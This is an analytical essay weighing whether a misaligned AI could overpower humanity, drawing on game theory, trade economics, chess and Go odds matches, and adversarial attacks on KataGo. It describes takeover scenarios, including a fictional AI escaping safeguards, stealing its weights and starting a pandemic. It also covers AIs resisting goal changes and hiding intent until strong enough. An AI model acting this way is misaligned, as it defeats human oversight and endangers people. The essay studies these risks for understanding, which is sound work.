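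With three or more options, the machine is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If an option has one certain outcome, its value depends only on how much the machine likes that outcome, so it can be high or low. When many outcomes are possible, the option's value is an average of likes and dislikes, which tends to fall in the middle and is less often the highest. On Gallow's assumptions, the spread in an option's value is proportional to √(Σp²), where each p is the probability of one of its outcomes. That is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. The resulting bias can be mild. In Gallow's illustration, the machine chooses three options of differing certainty with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

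Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping present desires and one towards actions that leave more choices for later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Taking over the world could even reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

The bias towards keeping present desires could cause conflict even if the AI wanted nothing that humans own, because people will want to correct a flawed AI and it would have a reason to stop them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who wants to become a pianist but doesn't practise is failing to pursue her goal. If she stops wanting to be a pianist, she no longer has that goal to pursue. This shows that a change of goals need not be irrational. However, a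 machine that plans by comparing outcomes can foresee that its altered successor would calculate fewer digits of π, and it can count that against the change before it happens.

These objections still leave a tendency to keep options open, which is much weaker than a drive to take everything. A traveller might pay extra for a refundable ticket to keep her options open without trying to buy the airline.

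Nobody will build an AI with random desires, though. Companies train AI systems to do useful work, and more money and computing power nearly always help with the most valuable long-term jobs, such as running a profitable business or curing as many diseases as possible. Realistic training should therefore make an AI more considerate than one with random desires, but also more inclined to seek resources. Competition becomes likely if the AI's goal can absorb unlimited resources and nothing else it values restrains it, but it isn't inevitable for every goal.

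### Would peace pay better?

Even an AI that wants unlimited resources might prefer to buy them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that advanced AI systems will have goals that differ somewhat from ours, and ask what each side would rationally do under today's law, which treats an AI as its maker's property. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has strong reason to resist, and they cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. People would then try harder to shut the AI down, which would give it more reason to strike first.

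Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure and are not theirs. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
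| Humans keep the peace | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Humans attack | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get a payoff of 8 by attacking and 5 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 2 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 2 each.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would solve the problem, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable, and because it makes the AI better off only by making humans worse off. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI could then make billions of ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. A contract not to destroy each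 other wouldn't work, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

Suppose years of such trade add 10 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, making it 15 each. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 8, so peace is now the best reply to peace. But war is still the best reply to war, so each side has to trust the other to some extent. With these numbers, keeping the peace is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below 7 in 9, or about 78%.

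The result also depends on the AI being unable to win without heavy losses. If it could take everything with few losses, so that attacking a peaceful humanity brought it 20 instead of 8, trade worth 15 would no longer deter it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are no panacea. Their argument is most convincing for AI roughly as capable as humans, and it gets weaker as the AI stands to lose less from fighting and humans have less to offer.

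### What humans could sell

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to people who hope that AI will trade with us. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2023) says she thinks the slogan is wrong about ants, because they could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as clearing out pipes, chasing other insects off crops and finding leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guessed that they could be hired for $5 a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

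Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we'd give in return. If we could, we might offer them a plate of honey to leave the house instead of poisoning them. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply. But Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything humans can. People could then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. People could still offer to get out of the way, but that offer is only worth something if they have somewhere else to go.

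Humans could gain from trading with an AI even if they were worse than it at everything. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the principle that each side gains by doing the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 circuit boards or 100 shirts in an hour, while a person can make one board or one shirt. To make a shirt, the AI gives up 10 boards, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes shirts and trades each one to the AI for between 1 and 10 boards, both gain.

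Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could keep some value even after AI became better at every valuable task, because humans and AI could still both gain from trade. For example, in a ten-hour day, a woman working for herself could make 5 shirts and 5 boards. If she instead makes 10 shirts and trades 5 of them to an AI for 5 boards each, she ends the day with 5 shirts and 25 boards. The AI gives up 25 boards for the shirts, whereas making them itself would have meant making 50 fewer boards.

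### A wage too low to live on

The example leaves out the resources needed to keep the woman alive. Suppose the land and energy that feed and house her for a day would otherwise let the AI make 200 boards. In an open market, she would have to give at least 200 boards for them. The AI will never give more than 10 boards for a shirt, because making one itself would mean making only 10 fewer boards, so she can earn at most 100 boards by selling all ten shirts. Although every sale benefits both sides, she can't earn enough to live.

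Her situation gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both tasks, it still gives up 10 boards for each shirt it makes, so she still earns at most 100 boards a day. But the AI can now make 2,000 boards with the land and energy she needs to live, which makes them ten times as expensive for her even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, made the same point about horses in a 2024 essay. He argued that the theory of comparative advantage does not guarantee that it is profitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive.

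If the woman owns the land, she doesn't need the wage, because she can grow her own food or live on the rent. In a world like this, people would survive through property, and trade would protect them only as far as it gave AI a reason to respect what they own. That reason may be weak. If the AI buys all ten shirts at 5 boards each, it saves 50 boards a day by trading with her. It would gain 200 boards a day by taking her land, so trading is the better choice only if taking and holding the land would cost more than 150 boards a day. Laws, police and other AI systems that benefit from secure property could raise that cost.

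### The price of sparing Earth

An AI might leave people alone because it would give up very little by doing so. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build solar collectors all around the Sun might leave a gap for Earth and still capture nearly all of the light. This is part of why Greenblatt expects survivors.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disputes the argument that an AI would leave Earth alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. The same share of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, would be about $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it; he needs some reason to want to. Similarly, an AI that always prefers more energy to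 less will prefer to have Earth's share too, however much it can get elsewhere.

He is right that an AI would need some reason to spare humans, even if doing so took very little of its resources. But a very weak reason would be enough. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the AI spares the human region if it values that region more than what it would gain by stripping it of resources, and here the gain is tiny. Rich people give small sums to causes they care about only slightly, and an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing might come to care about people at least that much. Even less concern would be enough if extra energy mattered less to the AI the more it already had.

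A pessimist can answer that an AI with slight concern for humans might not care about them as they are. It might use Earth's share of sunlight for creatures it found more pleasing, much as people who love dogs have bred them to be very different from wolves. Comparing Earth's share with the Sun's whole output also assumes that the AI has already spread through the solar system. Before it can leave Earth, nearly all the energy and materials it can reach are here, so sparing people would mean giving up a far larger share of what it has, and those people could still try to switch it off or build a rival.

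## How large a head start can offset a gap in skill: evidence from chess and Go

If people and a misaligned AI fought over resources, the AI might plan better, but people would start with nearly all the land, factories and weapons. Chess players have long set skill against resources by playing games at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Computers now play far better than any human, so games at odds against them measure how large a head start people need against a stronger machine, at least in chess.

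Both pessimists and sceptics argue from chess. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He saw no point in discussing how the amateur would lose, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Cohen's remark about being outfoxed and the sixth assumption of his 2022 paper make much the same claim. The pseudonymous blogger titotal disputed Miles's argument in 2023, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. A sceptical essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, draws the opposite lesson to Miles. It estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would be about 2,000 rating points weaker without its queen, so an ordinary grandmaster should "reliably crush" it.

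### What a gap in rating predicts

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For equal players d is 0, so E is ½. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

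| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 1 in 101 |
| 2,450 | 0.99999925 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

The best program is rated roughly 800 points above the best human. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. When titotal faced Stockfish 14, the gap was about 2,450 points. He put his own rating at about 1100 and the program's at 3549, which gave him his chance of 1 in 1.3 million.

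Nobody has checked the formula for such a large gap in skill, and titotal thought his real chance of winning was even lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. Even if the figure is wrong by a factor of a hundred, an amateur without a head start could not realistically expect to win.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it at full strength on the website Lichess, where it calculated for one second per move. He reported no time limit for himself. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full side has 39 points besides the king.

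| Stockfish started without | Points, titotal to Stockfish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | He won the first three games and lost only one of ten |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | He lost, won, lost and won |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | He drew after about 20 games and first won about 30 games later |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | He lost every one of a few games |

With the extra queen, he avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He started with 30% more material than Stockfish. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would increase his lead to 50%, or 27 points to 18, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps. He estimated that the queen made him as strong as a player rated about 3900.

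The rook helped him much less than two bishops did, although they differ by only one point in the usual count. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so at first he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook mattered, he had usually lost most of his lead.

titotal concluded that the victory of brains over brawn is not "obvious". Miles's reasoning would also predict that Stockfish wins without its queen, but it didn't. However clever one side is, a large enough disadvantage in resources will defeat it. titotal added that people might therefore use a less intelligent AI that they could control to help defeat a more intelligent one that they couldn't.

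The same essay also gives optimists reason for caution, because when titotal was a child, his father used to beat him at chess even after giving up his own queen. In a passage titotal quotes, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the chess program Komodo, explains that a head start is worth more to a better player. Kaufman values an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker side is an international master, the title below grandmaster, but at perhaps 50 points for an average eight-year-old. Children give pieces away so often that one extra piece hardly matters. Resources therefore help only people who know how to use them, and nobody knows whether humanity facing a superintelligence would be more like the adult titotal or the eight-year-old.

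### Programs that learned to play a piece down

Many readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves by assuming that the other player will find the best reply, so it gives no weight to a trap that a perfect player would see through, even if an amateur would fall into it nine times out of ten. Its developers also designed it for games that start level. An engine built to exploit human mistakes might do far better, and titotal himself suspected that a grandmaster might give him more trouble by choosing positions he would find difficult.

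Results from conventional programs had been encouraging for humans. In April 2020 David Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster, beat Komodo 5-1 over six games in which the program started without a knight. Each side had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. In *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, published by Chess.com, Doggers quoted Kaufman as saying that a full knight was "just too much" to give a grandmaster at that speed.

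Komodo's rating was about 900 points higher than Smerdon's, which on equal terms would have meant an expected score of 99.5 out of 100 for the machine. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon described how he overcame this gap. He lost the first game after a blunder in the opening, then began exchanging pieces even at a disadvantage, once giving up a pawn to get the queens off the board. On the second day he blocked the centre with pawns, which left Komodo few chances for tactics. He found that his best policy was to simplify the position, even when another move was stronger.

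Other people then trained Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess with a neural network, to stop humans from doing this. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the program's developers trained it further on games in which it started without a knight, against a program that imitated strong human players. The resulting program avoids exchanges where it can. Kaufman, who now runs the Leela odds programs on his home computers, explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

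The table shows how people have done since, with Smerdon's match for comparison. Times are for each player, and the human score comes first.

| Date | Human | Program | Missing piece | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | Komodo | Knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | 5–1 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Leela | Knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | 3–15 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Leela | Knight | Classical (hours) | 4.5–3.5 |
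| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Leela | Knight | 3 min + 2 s per move | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela | Knight | 3 min + 2 s per move | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela | Rook | 3 min + 2 s per move | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Leela | Rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | 9–22 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to the objection because the handicap and the clock were the same. Komodo scored 17% of the possible points and Leela scored 83%. The match with Lenderman was unofficial, and two grandmasters are a small sample. But Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, also won only 3 games and drew 8 out of 21 against grandmasters. Kaufman reports that the Leela odds programs also do much better than any normal program against software trained on human games. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from learning to play with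 a handicap.

At faster speeds, the best players in the world rarely won even with an extra knight. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reported that Nakamura won the first of his 16 games and none of the others. His score of 12.5% was still better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. When Nakamura played the program that starts without a rook, he expected the bigger handicap to help him more, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

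Even a queen's head start may not be enough in very fast games. In games of one minute per player, the queenless program won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against opponents rated over 3000 for such games on Lichess. Kaufman gave these numbers in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. He estimated the program's rating at 3350, about level with the site's top human. So the claim that a grandmaster would reliably crush a queenless superhuman program does not hold at that speed.

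titotal's result does not survive unchanged either. Kaufman thinks a person now needs nearly the strength of an international master, about 2400, just to break even against the queenless program in blitz, meaning games of a few minutes. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 would then score about 1 point in 1,800 games, although ratings from slow and fast games are not strictly comparable. Against Stockfish, with no clock, titotal had won nine times out of ten.

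### What time is worth

People do much better when they have longer to think. Benjamin beat Leela at knight odds in a slow, classical match. That same month Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored half a point in nine fast games. Kaufman thought Nakamura would be about even with the knight-odds program if he had 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move.

The tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 gave people their best conditions yet. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes prize money for wins and draws, players seated together to prevent cheating, and a clock of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Starting without one rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so it performed like a player rated 2321, though many of them were teenagers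 who were probably stronger than their ratings suggested.

Leela's opponents rarely lost through an obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something or ran short of time. In Stockfish's analysis of the games, every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97%, but some players scored above 90% and still lost.

Kaufman estimated from these games that, at classical speed, a person would break even at a rating of about 2400 with an extra rook and 2600 with an extra knight. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, is rated about 2850, so he should still beat Leela at knight odds if he has hours to think. The usual way of counting material also looks misleading. Kaufman values a knight at the start of the game at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, where 1 is the handicap of starting without the pawn in front of the king's bishop. On that scale two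 bishops are worth far more than a rook, as titotal had found.

Kaufman also compared the Jerusalem games with Leela's fast games at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters, and estimated that the longer clock made a difference of about 600 rating points. In an otherwise even match, a gap that large would reduce the weaker side's expected score to 3%. Leela moved quickly in both sets of games, so nearly all of the extra thinking time went to the humans.

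People also improve with practice. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which it gives up its queen for a knight. On the first day, with about 3 minutes per player, Leela scored over 86%. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, but several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, had a losing record on his first day but won the prize with a total of 20 to 14.

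The next challenge opened on 21 March 2026. Leela would start without its two knights, and each player would have 3 minutes per game, with no time added after each move. The prize would go to the first player to win at least ten games and lead Leela overall. Kaufman expected that winning it would again take someone who had been rated above 2700 or was that strong in blitz.

Three-quarters of the people surveyed before Smerdon's 2020 match expected the machine to win easily, and hardly anyone expected a close contest. Smerdon thought people weighing a huge advantage in skill against a huge advantage in material tended to look at only one of them. The people surveyed overrated the machine, and five years later Nakamura made the opposite mistake by overrating the rook. This tendency also matters for predictions about a war between humanity and a superintelligence, where people who are certain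 of the outcome have two even larger advantages to weigh and no past matches to learn from.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Chess odds assume that the machine is better at every part of the game. In Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones, researchers found that a vastly superhuman program can still have a weakness that a beginner would not.

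In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's neural network for its response to any position. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely.

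The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

Looking further ahead helped KataGo only a little. Search is measured in "visits", or steps of look-ahead, before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

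The adversary is a terrible Go player that human amateurs can beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of skill can represent these results, including Elo, which assigns each player one number.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Knowing one trick was enough to overcome the program's large advantage in both resources and general skill.

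KataGo's developers easily defended it against the known form of the ring attack, but a variant still worked. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the new version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the attack.

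Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own method of training from hand-written positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary to find an attack and then training the defender to stop it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

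| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
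| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking back what it needs. The three defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. But none of the defences made the program safe from new attacks, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on a ring that people easily learn to defend against.

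These results show that a machine far above human level can still have crude weaknesses. But KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this weakness until a program found it after a great deal of practice against a copy that could not learn or fight back. Developers can attack copies of their own AI in this way before they release it. Once an AI is resisting them, people may not get the chance to lose thousands of times while they search for a weakness.

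An AI could also look for people's weaknesses. Leela did a mild version of this when it trained for odds games against imitations of human players. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* suggests that an AI could defeat humans in a fight for control of the future even if it were worse than them at some things. It points out that Stockfish beats everyone even though it cannot judge some positions that people judge easily.

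### How far a game resembles the real contest

A big enough head start beats a given advantage in skill, so superior intelligence alone doesn't imply that humans would lose. This modest but important part of titotal's argument survives, but the experiments don't show how big the head start would have to be. In chess, the head start needed against a machine changed greatly within a few years, and it still depends on the time limit and the machine's training. titotal admits that his games reveal very little about what advantage over a real AI would be equivalent to an extra queen, except that it would have to be far greater than having 30% more people.

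Humans would start much further ahead than anyone in these matches. An AI that had just begun to act against its makers might own nothing, and would depend on people for its electricity and computers. People could also attack those computers, and titotal writes that it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". In chess terms, the AI would have only a king, which even a beginner can learn to beat.

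But this comparison assumes both players know the game has begun. Leela has to make its first move with the rook already gone, whereas an AI in a weak position could wait, do useful work and behave well until its position improved. One of titotal's readers objected that catching a rogue AI early is itself "a battle of brains", in which the smarter side has the advantage. If that is right, humans can't count on fighting when their lead is largest.

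In chess, both players also know every legal move and can see the whole board. Leela can't bribe its opponent, invent a new piece or get an opposing piece to change sides. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent party. Skill may therefore matter more in the real world than in chess, because the most effective move might be one that people had never thought to guard against.

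Fixed rules also help machines. Leela and KataGo became superhuman by playing enormous numbers of games under the same rules they would later face. No AI could practise taking over the world like this, because no simulation reproduces how billions of people and their institutions would react. Its first real attempt would probably include moves it had never tried, against opponents it had never faced in that situation. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* rejects the idea that an AI could take over by playing "3-dimensional chess", and one of its themes is how hard it is to predict the future.

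The human side would also consist of many people rather than one player. They could consult one another and use other AI systems, whereas anyone suspected of taking a computer's advice was ineligible for Kaufman's prizes. But unlike chess pieces, which go wherever the player moves them, people could disagree or act too slowly, and some might help the AI for money or out of conviction.

Speed probably matters more in the real world than in a board game. Chess players take turns, so even a machine that chooses its move in a second has to wait for the human. In a real conflict, it could act many times before people had agreed on a response. People gained the 600 points in Jerusalem because the clock let them think for minutes while the machine waited. A conflict that gave them months to notice what was happening and consider what to do would favour them in the same way, but they would not have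 that advantage if it were over in hours.

Finally, a chess player keeps their pieces unless the opponent captures them, but people could voluntarily give AI systems control of power grids, factories and weapons because the systems run them better or more cheaply. An AI that turned against humans after that would already have substantial resources.

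## Whether greater intelligence would be enough to defeat humanity

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity's head start in land, factories and weapons would not save it from a superintelligence. They compare such a fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025).

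### How a superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level, because no law of physics requires silicon to remain inferior to brains. They also think a superintelligence could run at least 10,000 times as fast as a human mind on existing hardware, because the switches in a computer chip flip far more often than neurons fire. At that speed, it could do as much thinking in a day as a person does in 27 years. It takes decades to raise and educate an engineer, but an AI could copy itself in minutes, and each copy would know everything the original knew. It wouldn't need a body at first, since it could get people to do physical work for it by persuading, paying or deceiving them.

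Yudkowsky and Soares expect much of a superintelligence's power to come from technology that nobody has invented yet. People today can hardly guess what that technology would be, just as a scientist in 1850 could hardly have guessed most of the inventions of the following century. But Yudkowsky and Soares think biology gives some idea of what is possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their design is poor because evolution can only make small changes to what already exists. In a giraffe, for example, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck and back up, a detour that any engineer would avoid. A superintelligence could plan its designs, so it might build far better machines on the same tiny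 scale.

Algae show that such machines can exist, but not that anyone could design better ones quickly. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. Shariatmadari adds that someone who has been that wrong before can still be right.

The comparison with the cavalry has a similar gap. A modern army would beat the cavalry because it would arrive with its weapons already made. If a modern engineer went back to 1825 alone with only their knowledge, the cavalry would win easily. The engineer would need years of help from miners, craftsmen and funders before that knowledge was much use in battle, and a superintelligence would start in much the same position.

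Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story about how an AI might get from knowledge to weapons. Their fictional AI, Sable, gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. It then invents microscopic self-copying factories and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes. For example, better security at AI companies might stop the theft, and better security at laboratories might stop the pandemic. This criticism is fair to the story, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean the story only as an illustration and would expect a blocked superintelligence to try something else.

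### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think arguments like this one start by wrongly treating intelligence as a single thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide it into capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They think people can use laws, incentives and the design of institutions to stop capability from turning into power in the first place. They reject the view that more capable AI inevitably becomes more powerful, which would make safety depend on controlling the AI.

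They support this with human history. People today are far more powerful than people were 10,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same. Their extra power comes from tools and from the knowledge that earlier generations left them. AI is another such tool, so a misaligned AI would face people equipped with other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those systems on the human side, and that the systems might collude with one another. How much the extra tools would help therefore depends on how well people can align slightly less advanced AI.

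Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, makes a similar point about individuals in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin should be among the most intelligent people alive. If it means skill with abstract ideas, it has little to do with power, since physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire.

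The comparison between people is weaker evidence than it looks, because people differ so little in intelligence. Height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball player scores most, but a team of adults will beat a team of six-year-olds. Similarly, humans rule over chimpanzees even though physicists don't rule over politicians. The example of Britain even supports the pessimists. A reader of Patel's essay replied that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories, so it could have the advantages of a whole nation of inventors like Trevithick.

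Authority and trust are harder for an AI to get. Institutions are slow to give new technology important jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind the technology's capabilities in fields where mistakes are dangerous. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis that a long causal chain connects gains in capability to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. Regulators and cautious managers can act at many points in that chain.

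However, these limits apply mainly to an AI that waits for permission. A hospital can refuse to let an AI prescribe drugs, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone there deciding to let them in. Institutions can also hurry to adopt AI if they fear a competitor or an enemy will adopt it first. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't automatically bring power, but an AI could still gain it by theft, by deception or because people rushed to hand it over.

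### What nobody can predict

Chance also limits what thinking can achieve. If all the evidence anyone could gather leaves a 70% chance that an official will accept a bribe, a superintelligence can't predict the official's decision with any more certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of irreducible uncertainty to keep AI from doing much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

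A long plan can fail through chance alone. If it has ten steps, and each has an unavoidable 30% chance of failing, the whole plan works with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But a good planner would prepare alternatives. With three independent ways to complete each step, the chance of completing a given step rises to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance of completing all ten to about 76%.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the AI. If the official refuses the bribe and calls the police, the AI may never get to try its second option. Uncertainty therefore protects people much better when they notice failed attempts and respond to them. It also protects them better against a plan that needs particular people to cooperate than against one that needs only anyone willing to accept a well-paid job without asking who the employer is. The AI wouldn't have to persuade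 such helpers to act against what they saw as their own interests.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

A fast thinker still has to wait for the results of experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the two hours to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72 minutes, which makes the trip only 2.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast car couldn't make it more than three times as fast, because the shopping itself takes an hour.

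In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and an AI thinks s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a new technology would take human researchers ten years, with 90% of the time spent thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast would need about one year, nearly all of it spent waiting. Making the AI think a million times as fast would save only about eight more hours, so it could finish much sooner only by shortening the experiments.

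Yudkowsky and Soares think a more intelligent AI could spend less time waiting for experimental results. It might find the answer in existing data, or replace one slow test with many quick ones run at the same time. It might build faster laboratory equipment, or a device designed to work if any of its ten best guesses was true. If such methods removed nine-tenths of the waiting, a project that would otherwise take a year would take about 37 days.

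They give two historical examples. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 solar eclipse, so careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, which let them map most of the genome in the last two years.

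Neither example supports a 90% reduction. Einstein was working on planets and light, where a few simple laws fit very precise observations, whereas a living cell has thousands of interacting parts, and old data can't reveal what nobody has measured. The genome project was due to take 15 years and finished two years early, a saving of only 13%, although its rapid progress at the end suggests that better methods from the start could have saved much more time.

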